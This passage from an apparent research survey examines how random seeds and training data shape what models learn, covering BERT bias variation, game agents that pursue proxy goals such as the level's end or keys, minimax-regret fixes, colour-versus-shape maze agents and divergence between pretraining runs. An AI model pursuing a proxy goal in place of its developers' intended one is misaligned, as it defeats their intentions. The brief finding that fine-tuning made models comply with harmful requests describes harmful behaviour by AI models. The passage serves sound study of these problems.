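Those 100 copies all started from the same pretrained weights, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would make them vary even more. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) tested this by pretraining BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data orders, then fine-tuning each model five times for each task. On ordinary sentence pairs, two models agreed on 93.6% of labels if they came from the same pretraining run and 90.1% if they came from different ones. On the pairs designed to defeat the shortcuts, agreement fell to 88.3% within a pretraining run and 81.9% between runs. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

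Their main example is gender bias. They built systems on top of each BERT model to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. They scored bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the model's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. A score of zero means the model's errors don't follow the statistics. Accuracy was nearly the same for every pretraining seed, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

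Some of that range comes from training the pronoun system. To see how much, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five systems built on each pretrained model. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference. They also trained 25 more systems on each of five pretrained models. The average was 0.57 for one pretraining seed and 0.37 for another.

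The researchers then changed the recipe by pretraining each model for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The bias score fell for most seeds, and the mean fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The new scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlapped with the earlier range, so someone comparing one treated model with an untreated model from a different seed could have concluded that the treatment did nothing.

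D'Amour and colleagues found much the same with a larger version of BERT, which they pretrained five times, fine-tuning each pretrained model 20 times. Accuracy on a pronoun task ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed changed the correlation about as much as changing the type of model. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that bias scores for individual professions correlated only weakly between BERT models with different pretraining seeds, so two models could be equally biased on average but biased about different jobs.

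### Rules and goals

These classifiers don't have goals in the behavioural sense. Each takes one input and returns one label, without acting over several steps or working around obstacles to reach an outcome. The runs differed in the labelling rules they learned.

The word-reuse rule is still the closest thing to a proxy goal in a classifier, and the models applied it competently. A run that scored 0% on examples like "the lawyer visited the doctor" gave the same wrong answer every time, which guessing or confusion would not produce. The BERT results are therefore better evidence about goals than the results on pixelated photographs, where the networks had mostly lost the ability to do the task.

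The same mechanism carries over to agents: ordinary recipes leave some choices open that ordinary tests don't detect, and chance settles some of them. It is unclear whether an agent's goal would be one of those choices. A goal affects nearly everything an agent does, so training might fix it more consistently across runs than a rule that matters only for unusual sentences. But the feedback loop in reinforcement learning could amplify a small chance difference early in training. Agents in mazes, which act over many steps, are a more direct test.

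Changing only the seed probably also finds fewer solutions than a recipe allows. D'Amour and colleagues call their protocol conservative for this reason, and expect that varying the optimizer, the batch size and other choices usually made by habit would turn up many more models with equal test scores. Methods that deliberately search for several solutions can also find them. The researchers also warn that an average of many runs isn't necessarily safer than one carefully chosen run, because some of the models in the average may generalize badly.

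### What holds for larger models

Using a larger model doesn't necessarily reduce the variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases, and tested them on data like their training data. After removing the variation due to the particular test examples, it put the standard deviation of the error rate at 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

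Speech recognition provides the closest later match to the finding that models with equal test scores can behave differently. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model built on a language model of two billion weights, using 460 hours of clear recordings and six seeds. All six runs started from identical weights. On recordings similar to the training data, the share of words they got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection outside the training data, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the similar recordings did worst. In another collection, Black speakers had the highest error rates, and those rates varied by 4.68 points between seeds.

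When the comparison was repeated with a model of eight billion weights, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points. These results don't show that the larger model is more stable, because they come from only three seeds, and the gap between the best and worst runs tends to be smaller with three runs than with six.

More varied training data reduced the seed's influence. With 960 hours of recordings, including a more diverse set, the seed mattered more than how strongly the model compresses the audio, a major design choice, in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23 of 30. Variation between seeds had grown when Ginjala and colleagues went from 100 to 460 hours by adding more recordings of the same clear kind. McCoy and colleagues expected broader training data to have roughly the effect seen at 960 hours, although a separate test of variety against quantity was inconclusive.

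For text, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) found significant variation between fine-tuning seeds in large language models, both in overall scores and in answers to individual questions. It used standard language benchmarks, so it didn't test whether runs learn different shortcuts. Repeated pretraining of larger models may give a different result, since *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds became more similar again late in pretraining, while smaller ones never did.

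The evidence on socially important behaviour is also thinner for large models than for BERT. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers have done little work on how chance in fine-tuning affects the models' biases. One exception is *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which fine-tuned several models on ordinary instruction data with five seeds per setting and measured how often they went along with harmful requests. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every setting regardless of the seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most variable setting, a Llama model with one billion weights scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on harmfulness.

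## Game agents that learn the same wrong goal in run after run

All hundred BERT copies failed on passive sentences, so changing the seed doesn't always change the rule a model learns. The same appears to be true of goals in the game-playing agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. The researchers altered games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates each level so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. A typical run used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

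### Three games and three proxies

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agents pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in any reachable place | The right-hand end |
| Maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | The upper right corner |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Keys |

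In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately: dying or getting stuck, and reaching the end of the level without the coin. Only the second is evidence of a wrong goal. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so they also worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. The trained agents missed the coin less often than that, even when it had always been at the end of the level during training. They may therefore have been slightly drawn to the coin, although they generally ran past it.

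A second team followed the same training set-up and got a similar result, reported in the paper *CoinRun* (2023). Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The 3.6-point gap needn't mean that the agent wanted the coin, because an agent that avoids enemies lives longer than a script that doesn't, and so has more chances to hit the coin by accident. In one test level, the agent repeatedly jumped at the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

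The maze result is much like the one in CoinRun. The agent, drawn as a mouse, went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese when it was elsewhere.

In keys and chests, the agent instead learned to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. It earned reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Keys earned nothing themselves, but they were scarce in training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In the test levels the agent could use only half of the keys, yet it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

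### What the paper reports about seeds

Langosco and colleagues write that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across multiple random seeds. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of seeds or the fraction of runs that learned each proxy. Consistency across thirty runs would be much stronger evidence than consistency across three, and an occasional run could have behaved differently.

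There is still good reason to expect the runs to agree. In the earlier toy model with two features, making one feature three times as large was enough for every run that started near zero to rely on it. Something similar probably happens in CoinRun, because moving right brings the agent closer to reward in every training level, while pursuing the coin requires the network to pick out a small object and steer by it. The random starting weights would have to favour the coin very strongly to make up for that.

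A single run can also produce two proxies. The agents had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Both were built on one shared network for processing images, and training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

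The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall at the end of the level, so its proxy was to be next to the wall. An actor with the same proxy should have stopped there in the version of the game where the agent could walk through the wall, but the actor went through all 114 times that it reached it. The actor's proxy was to move right.

The actor and the critic learned from the same levels in the same run, so the seed doesn't explain this difference. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases. Agents from different runs could therefore pursue different things even if their critics agree, and only the actor's behaviour shows what an agent pursues.

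### A few unusual levels can change the goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares helped more.

The wrong goal was harder to train out of the maze agents. The researchers trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the upper right corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because heading for the corner no longer always led to the cheese in training.

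The agent described earlier that gathered too many shields also behaved differently when its training changed. Shah and colleagues had trained it on episodes of 25 steps. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps sometimes had no monsters left during training, and in the test they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes as long as the test.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many such levels it takes. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy can do badly in it. They built three small maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For comparison, they also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. Two of the games were versions of the corner maze and of keys and chests. In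 the third, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and distinguishing levels put the two in different places.

With ordinary training, in which the levels come from a fixed mixture, the agents adopted the proxy unless distinguishing levels were common enough:

| Game | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Go to the right-hand end | 2%, with no smaller share tried |
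| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |

Below these shares, the agents did well on ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish in distinguishing ones, so they could still play.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained eight seeds per setting in the corner maze and three in a set of longer runs with the dish. They report averages over seeds but not how many seeds learned each goal. This matters most near the threshold, where an intermediate average could mean that half the runs learned the proxy and half didn't, or that every run learned a mixture. They also tested the first seed's agent in each setting by moving the cheese around a fixed maze with 122 possible positions. Some agents went for the cheese in most positions but had blind spots, so mixtures do occur. Because they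 mapped only one agent per setting, it's unclear whether another seed would have the same blind spots. Counting how many seeds learned each goal would be feasible, since an ordinary run in the corner maze took about 40 minutes.

### Why rare levels may not be enough

The theory in the study explains why a reward that is correct in every level can still leave the proxy in place. An agent's regret in a level is the best return that any agent could get there minus the return it actually gets. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has no regret on the other levels. If its average regret on the distinguishing ones is r, its average regret in training is

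(1 − α) × 0 + α × r = αr

If α is 0.01 and r is 0.6, the agent falls short of the best possible average by only 0.006. Training that stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best may well stop with this one. In a setting where nine levels in ten are distinguishing, the same agent's regret is 0.54. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if α is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the best result, an agent that pursues only the proxy is among the possible outcomes. The theorem doesn't give the probability of that outcome, which depends on inductive bias and chance.

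Longer training should narrow the margin. In the dish game, when 0.1% of levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal, agents gradually stopped following the proxy after 200 million steps. When such levels were even rarer, 1.5 billion steps weren't enough to match what other training methods achieved in 200 million.

Those other methods aim at minimax regret, which means they evaluate an agent by its regret on the worst mixture of levels for it, not by its average on a fixed mixture. The agent in the example would have a regret of at least 0.6 however rare distinguishing levels were, so the problem would still affect training. In practice, the methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train it on those. One of them also edits stored levels to make similar ones.

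In the corner maze, every such method avoided the proxy when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. The strongest method combined editing with an exact calculation of the best possible return, and it worked well in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. The methods aren't reliable yet. Without the exact calculation, they estimate the best return from the highest one the agent has achieved in that level. In keys and chests, an agent seldom gets a high return by luck when there are few chests, so the estimates were poor and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

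### When the seed matters less than the data

How easy a proxy is to learn may affect the goal an agent learns as much as how often the proxy fails. The agents in the dish game saw the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The cheese had one grid, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the dish six identical ones to make it stand out. When the dish had only one grid, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy at small shares of distinguishing levels. Adding grids made ordinary training much more likely to fail, although the reward and the maze layouts stayed the same.

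When one proxy is much easier to learn than the intended goal, a new seed will probably not change the goal the agent learns, but a small change to the training data can. A developer who retrained the CoinRun agent as an independent check on the first would most likely get a second agent that also ran past the coin. Moving the coin in 2% of levels would produce a better checker, but a developer who knew to do that would do it for the first agent too, and would have less need for a check. The minimax regret methods partly avoid this difficulty because they don't require anyone to name the proxy in advance. They do require that training can reach levels where the proxy fails, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

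The order in which an agent meets its training data can also affect the goal it learns. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes. Some agents learned one target and others learned two in succession. The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects, including shapes and colours it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two targets shared a feature, swapping the stages could change the agent's final preferences.

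Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they can't show how often repeated runs learn the same goal. But they fit a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Fit only to agents with one stage of training, it could also predict the preferences of agents with two. This would have worked poorly if the seed had determined most of these agents' preferences. The predictions weren't perfect, and with one run per history, the errors could come from chance or from the model.

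Chance might also matter by affecting when an agent's goal changes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent in a grid where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first wandered up and left. It then headed straight for the top-left region, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and only later went directly to the cheese wherever it was. So an agent can adopt a proxy goal and later drop it, even when most of its training levels don't favour the proxy. If separate runs made the last change at different times, stopping them all at the same step could leave some agents pursuing the corner and others the cheese.

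Measuring how often different seeds produce different goals requires training many agents with the same recipe and sorting them by what they pursue. Researchers have since done this using a fourth test from Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line must choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

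## Maze agents retrained over 1,000 times with only the seed changed

In that test, Langosco and colleagues put a yellow diagonal line at a random place in each training maze and rewarded the agent for reaching it. Because the line moved, the agent couldn't rely on location, as the agents that ran to the corner had. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape of its training goal. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line. It occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise moved competently.

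There is an obvious explanation. Colour is already present in the pixel values, while a network has to work out shape from several neighbouring pixels, so colour should be easier to learn. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether this is what happened and whether every run of the recipe would make the same choice. They trained just over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. The agents came from six recipes, and only the seed varied within each:

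| Training goal | Background | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 |
| White line | Black | 512 |
| Red line | Black | 100 |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 |
| Red line | Grey | 100 |

The seed determined both the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused agents from the same recipe to differ.

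### A smaller maze and two measurements

The original game made the agent's choice hard to interpret. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, 25 squares wide, each square is then two or three pixels across. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 mazes and found that the shrinking had erased the line in about half of them and the gem in about a fifth. The agent often couldn't see the red line, so its 89% is weaker evidence of a preference than it appears. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

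They therefore built a simpler version in which every maze was five squares by five with no dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours and ended the episode when the agent reached either one. Training one agent now took about 40 minutes of graphics processor time instead of 40 hours, which made hundreds of runs practical. The first agent they trained on a yellow line preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original.

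Each agent then played the same 1,000 mazes, which weren't in its training. The researchers measured capability by the average number of steps before the episode ended. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random took about 96. The average can mislead because an agent that takes 4 steps in most mazes but gets stuck in the rest might average 200, though the researchers found that this was rare.

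An agent's preference score is how often it reached one object before the other. Even an agent that pursues only the line will sometimes step on the gem because it lies on the way. In a test with a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. A score of 80% therefore counts as full preference for one object, and 20% as full preference for the other. With 1,000 mazes per test, the sampling error in a score is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 30 or 40 points between two agents is a real difference in behaviour.

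### Red, green and blue lines

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds, each for 10 million steps. The researchers gave all of them the original choice and then replaced the red line with a green one and a blue one.

| The yellow gem against | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| A red line | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
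| A green line | Many preferred the line and others the gem |
| A blue line | All preferred the gem, but some lost much of their capability |

Most agents remained capable with the red and green lines. Agent-3016 and Agent-3472, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek named after their seeds, had the same architecture, objective and training schedule, and both had learned to reach the yellow line. When offered a green line and a yellow gem, both were fully capable, but Agent-3016 preferred the line and Agent-3472 preferred the gem.

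Testing only with the original red line would have hidden this difference. Nearly all 100 agents behave the same way with a red line, which fits the report by Langosco and colleagues that the behaviour was consistent across seeds, but the same agents split when the line is green.

### One yellow line, two channels

The agents don't receive colours as people see them. Each picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, which hold the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is red and green together with no blue. On a plain black background, the objects appear in these channels:

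| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or gem | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible | Invisible |
| Blue line | Invisible | Invisible | Visible |
| White line or gem | Visible | Visible | Visible |

During training, an agent could find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, for the same reward. The two channels correspond to the two features that always agree in the earlier toy model. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the seed decided which channel an agent mainly used. An agent that relied on the red channel would barely detect a green line, so it would go to the gem. They expect an agent that relied on the green channel to prefer the green line.

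The second half of that proposal needs something more than channels. A yellow gem is as visible in the green channel as a green line is, so an agent that cared only about brightness in that channel would have no reason to pass the gem. The line does have the same shape as the training goal. A simple scoring rule, which is an illustration and not taken from their paper, shows how the two could combine. Suppose an agent gives weight r to the red channel and g to the green, with r + g = 1, and multiplies the score of any gem by s because its shape is unfamiliar. The yellow line then scores r + g = 1 for every agent, so training can't distinguish one set of values from another. The scores for the test objects do differ:

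| Agent | r | g | s | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly green channel | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mainly red channel | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Both channels, strict about shape | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

All three agents would look identical in training. But if each goes to the object with the higher score, the first prefers the green line to the gem and the gem to the red line, the second prefers the red line to the gem and the gem to the green line, and the third prefers either line to the gem.

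### Black backgrounds and the regression

The proposal did not by itself explain why, with textured backgrounds, far fewer agents preferred the red line to the gem than preferred the green line to it. If the choice of channel is arbitrary, the two numbers should be roughly equal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference arose because the textures' colours are not evenly spread over the three channels. A line may stand out better in one channel than in another, which would push most runs toward the same channel. Abdel Sadek and colleagues produced a comparable bias when they gave the dish six grids to make it more conspicuous.

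To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on the yellow line with plain black backgrounds and gave them 14 different choices. The results for red line against gem and green line against gem now looked much alike, which supports the suspicion about textures. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels. The agents that preferred the red line became somewhat less capable in this test, unlike those that preferred the green line. The researchers suggest that the colours of the walls or the mouse might explain this, but they didn't test it.

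They then asked whether the channel an agent used predicted its choice in the original test. For each of the 100 agents, they compared its preference for the green line over the red line with its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. An agent that mainly uses the green channel should have both preferences, because it barely detects the red line. The two preferences rose together, and the first accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second (R² = 0.56).

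That is good evidence that the channel matters, but it leaves nearly half the variation unexplained, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a tighter fit. Agent-8894 was a clear exception, preferring the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, like the third agent in the illustration. They suggest that it may have learned the shape of the line, and that its preference for green is weaker than its preference for lines.

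Another result counts against a purely channel-based account. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected every run to learn the same thing, because a red line appears in only one channel. But when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly. Both objects are visible in the red channel, so the choice of channel can't explain the split, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know what does. Perhaps the agents differed in how much weight they gave to shape. Or training on red goals may have left the network's response to green close to its random starting value, which would make a yellow line attractive to some agents and unattractive to others. Agent-1983, from the same group, capably pursued a blue line over a green one, although its training goal contained no blue.

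On grey backgrounds, where a line stands out in all three channels, the difference between red and green lines disappeared again for agents trained on a yellow line. But many more agents lost capability on these backgrounds, so the results are weaker evidence of what the agents pursued.

### Five hundred and twelve agents and a white line

The largest experiment used a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, which gives the agents more ways to learn the same task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Each agent received a preference score and a capability score for every pair, 22 numbers in all. They searched the results with clustering and outlier-detection tools, and by sorting them and checking the extremes.

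Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The gem matched the training goal's colour in all three channels but had the wrong shape, while the yellow line had the right shape but lacked blue, so Agent-439 appears to have put colour above shape. Langosco and colleagues' agent had appeared to do the same in 89% of its trials, but here it was the rarest behaviour among capable agents. The two tests aren't equivalent, because a yellow line shares two of white's three channels, while the red line in the earlier test shares one of yellow's two.

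Other agents were unusual in different ways:

- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as though they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-410 had a very strong preference for blue lines.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, but it strongly favoured purple lines.
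- Agent-9510 lost a large part of its capability when the maze contained two white lines.

The last two are partly failures of capability, so they are weaker evidence about goals. Some of this variety is also unsurprising, because sorting 512 agents by 22 measurements will turn up extremes. Agent-439's preference is still real, since the researchers measured it over 1,000 mazes, but how often training produces such a preference is much less certain, because there is only one case. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but this was probably noise. Its scores were all between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed the circular preference to chance.

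### Whether these preferences are goals

Under the behavioural definition, Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 have different goals, because each moved competently in situations unlike its training and different objectives best explain where they went. Their training differed only in the seed. This result is much closer to a difference in goals than the classifier results are.

However, an agent that relies on the red channel may be unable to detect a green line, in which case choosing the gem wouldn't show a preference. Testing the agent with a single green line in an otherwise empty maze would help to separate the two explanations. Reaching the line in about 4 steps would show that the agent could detect it, and so that going to the gem when both are present was a real preference, while wandering would show that it couldn't. The results would need careful interpretation, because some agents took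 only about 38 steps on average when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for random movement, so they must have had some way of searching a maze without seeing the objects.

The objection matters less for predicting what an agent will do, since an agent that can't detect red lines and one that ignores them will both leave those lines unvisited. But it does affect what we can conclude from the experiment about advanced systems. These agents may differ in how they recognize the target, whereas the worry about a model with a bad goal is that it recognizes what its developers want and pursues something else.

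The preferences also concern colour channels in a tiny maze. If the designer wanted agents to go to lines of any colour, Agent-3016 chose correctly when the line was green and Agent-3472 did not, but an agent with Agent-3016's habits would probably go past a red line. So retraining with a new seed could replace one unintended goal with another.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their simplified maze may not be varied enough for the agents to learn any meaningful generalization. They expect more complex agents that work from images to have a real preference for colour or shape, even if the maze agents don't. They also note that real photographs rarely contain pure colours that occupy only one or two channels. More broadly, they suggest that explanations of a model's behaviour may hold only for the particular trained copy studied. They cite the range of gender bias across the 25 BERT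 pretraining runs as a sign that goals might vary with the seed in larger models too. That is a reasonable guess, but the BERT result concerned bias in a classifier rather than a goal the model pursued.

### Richer agents

Brown and Young, whose agents generally chose by shape, tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and checked whether its choices fitted a single ranking. With a single ranking, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. Rankings fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This is some reason to treat maze agents' choices as preferences rather than accidents.

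Brown and Young also estimated how strongly each feature of a training goal influences an agent's later choices. On their scale, a cross shape scored 8.9, red 4.5, a diamond shape 3.5 and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, 1.6. An agent trained to reach a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained to reach a red diamond preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Whether an agent generalizes by colour or by shape therefore depends partly on which colour and shape it trained on. Their network, mazes and objects differed from those of Langosco and colleagues, so comparing the studies can't show why agents usually favoured shape in one and colour in the other.

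Agents that control simulated bodies face harder problems than small mazes. One such task is to make a two-legged cheetah run. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from the finding that independent runs with similar returns can still behave differently, and they propose a measure of how much:

V = E[ D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s)) ]

Here πᵢ(·|s) gives the run i agent's probabilities of taking each possible action in situation s, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The average is over pairs of independent runs and over the situations that agents from this recipe encounter.

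They also developed a way to lower V. Many agents estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action and choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where a higher α, called the temperature, makes the choice more random. Suppose two runs' estimates differ by at most Δ in some situation, and α is at least Δ/κ for some chosen κ. The logarithm of exp(Q(s, a)/α) then differs between the runs by at most Δ/α, which is no more than κ. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 adds a difference of at most κ, so the two agents' choices are within 2κ of each other on a standard measure of divergence. Agents should therefore act more randomly when they are unsure, because this keeps separate runs from committing to different actions before they have enough evidence.

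Because a run has no access to another run's estimates, Hussing and colleagues train two critics inside one run and use their disagreement as a substitute for disagreement between runs. Over 18 control tasks, this reduced the divergence between independent runs by up to a factor of about 100 and the variance of their returns by around half, while requiring modestly more training. So developers can partly control how differently runs of one recipe act.

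However, agents' actions do not always reveal their goals. Two simulated cheetahs might both pursue speed but score far apart on V because their gaits differ. V also counts only situations that agents meet in their training environment. Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 both went to the line in the yellow-line mazes, so they would probably look similar on V despite their different preferences.

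## Language models pretrained several times on the same data

Hussing and colleagues compared agents by the probabilities that each one gave to its possible actions. Researchers can compare base models in much the same way, because a base model only gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The comparison takes little compute and works on any text. But a base model hasn't had post-training, so the comparison gives only indirect evidence about goals.

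### Measuring the gap between two base models

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At one point in a text, let p(w) be the probability that model A gives to the word w, and q(w) the probability that model B gives it. The divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over all possible next words. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and only four words can follow:

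| Next word | Model A | Model B | p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.80 |
| floor | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| sofa | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| bed | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The divergence is 0.5 bits. Identical predictions would give zero, and there is no upper limit. Swapping the two models gives 0.6 bits, so the measure depends slightly on which model comes first.

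Both models rank "mat" first, so a test that recorded only each model's best guess would find no difference between them. Such tests are still useful, because they show whether two models would give the same answers in practice. Researchers often report the agreement as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On questions with four options, two models that guess at random agree 25% of the time. If two trained models agree on 62.5% of the questions, κ is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.5.

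### Runs drift apart and partly come back together

Fehlauer and colleagues applied the KL divergence to the PolyPythias models. They took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the models' predictions at 4,662 points in held-out text, using copies saved throughout training. The distance between runs went through four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Distance between runs | What the models do |
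|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to about 16 | Steady | Give every word nearly the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls quickly | Predict words by how common they are, mostly ignoring the context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises quickly | Begin to use the context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest | Settle on their final predictions |

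A full run lasts 143,000 steps, so the first three phases take up less than 2% of it. During the sharp divergence, every model was still getting better at predicting the text. The models had all been making the same crude predictions, based on word frequency, and each improved on them in a different way.

Runs of the larger models came back together faster. Runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had been before training, so Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that they never reach a shared solution. The larger models' pattern resembles a kind of low path dependence in which runs differ partway through training but end up alike. But the largest model had only 410 million weights, and its runs had moved closer together without becoming the same.

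It isn't clear why the runs start to reconverge when they do. Fehlauer and colleagues note that this coincides with the appearance of induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. They suggest that induction heads may stabilize training. But the warm-up, an early period in which developers gradually increase the size of the training updates, also ended at about step 2,000 in these runs. The researchers acknowledge that it may have affected their results.

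The runs agreed best on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less well on nouns, adjectives and verbs. On rare words they finished further apart than they had started. They ended no closer together on nouns than at the start, but generally converged more on verbs. The difference between runs also varied widely across individual predictions. On the researchers' scale, it was 0.06 when the next piece of text was the "'t" of a contraction, about 0.41 for a typical piece, and 2.87 for the capitalized fragment "LEY".

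### How large the gap is

A divergence is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the divergence between many pairs of models on the same 10,000 texts. Their figures are in bits per byte, where a byte is roughly one letter, so they aren't comparable with those of Fehlauer and colleagues.

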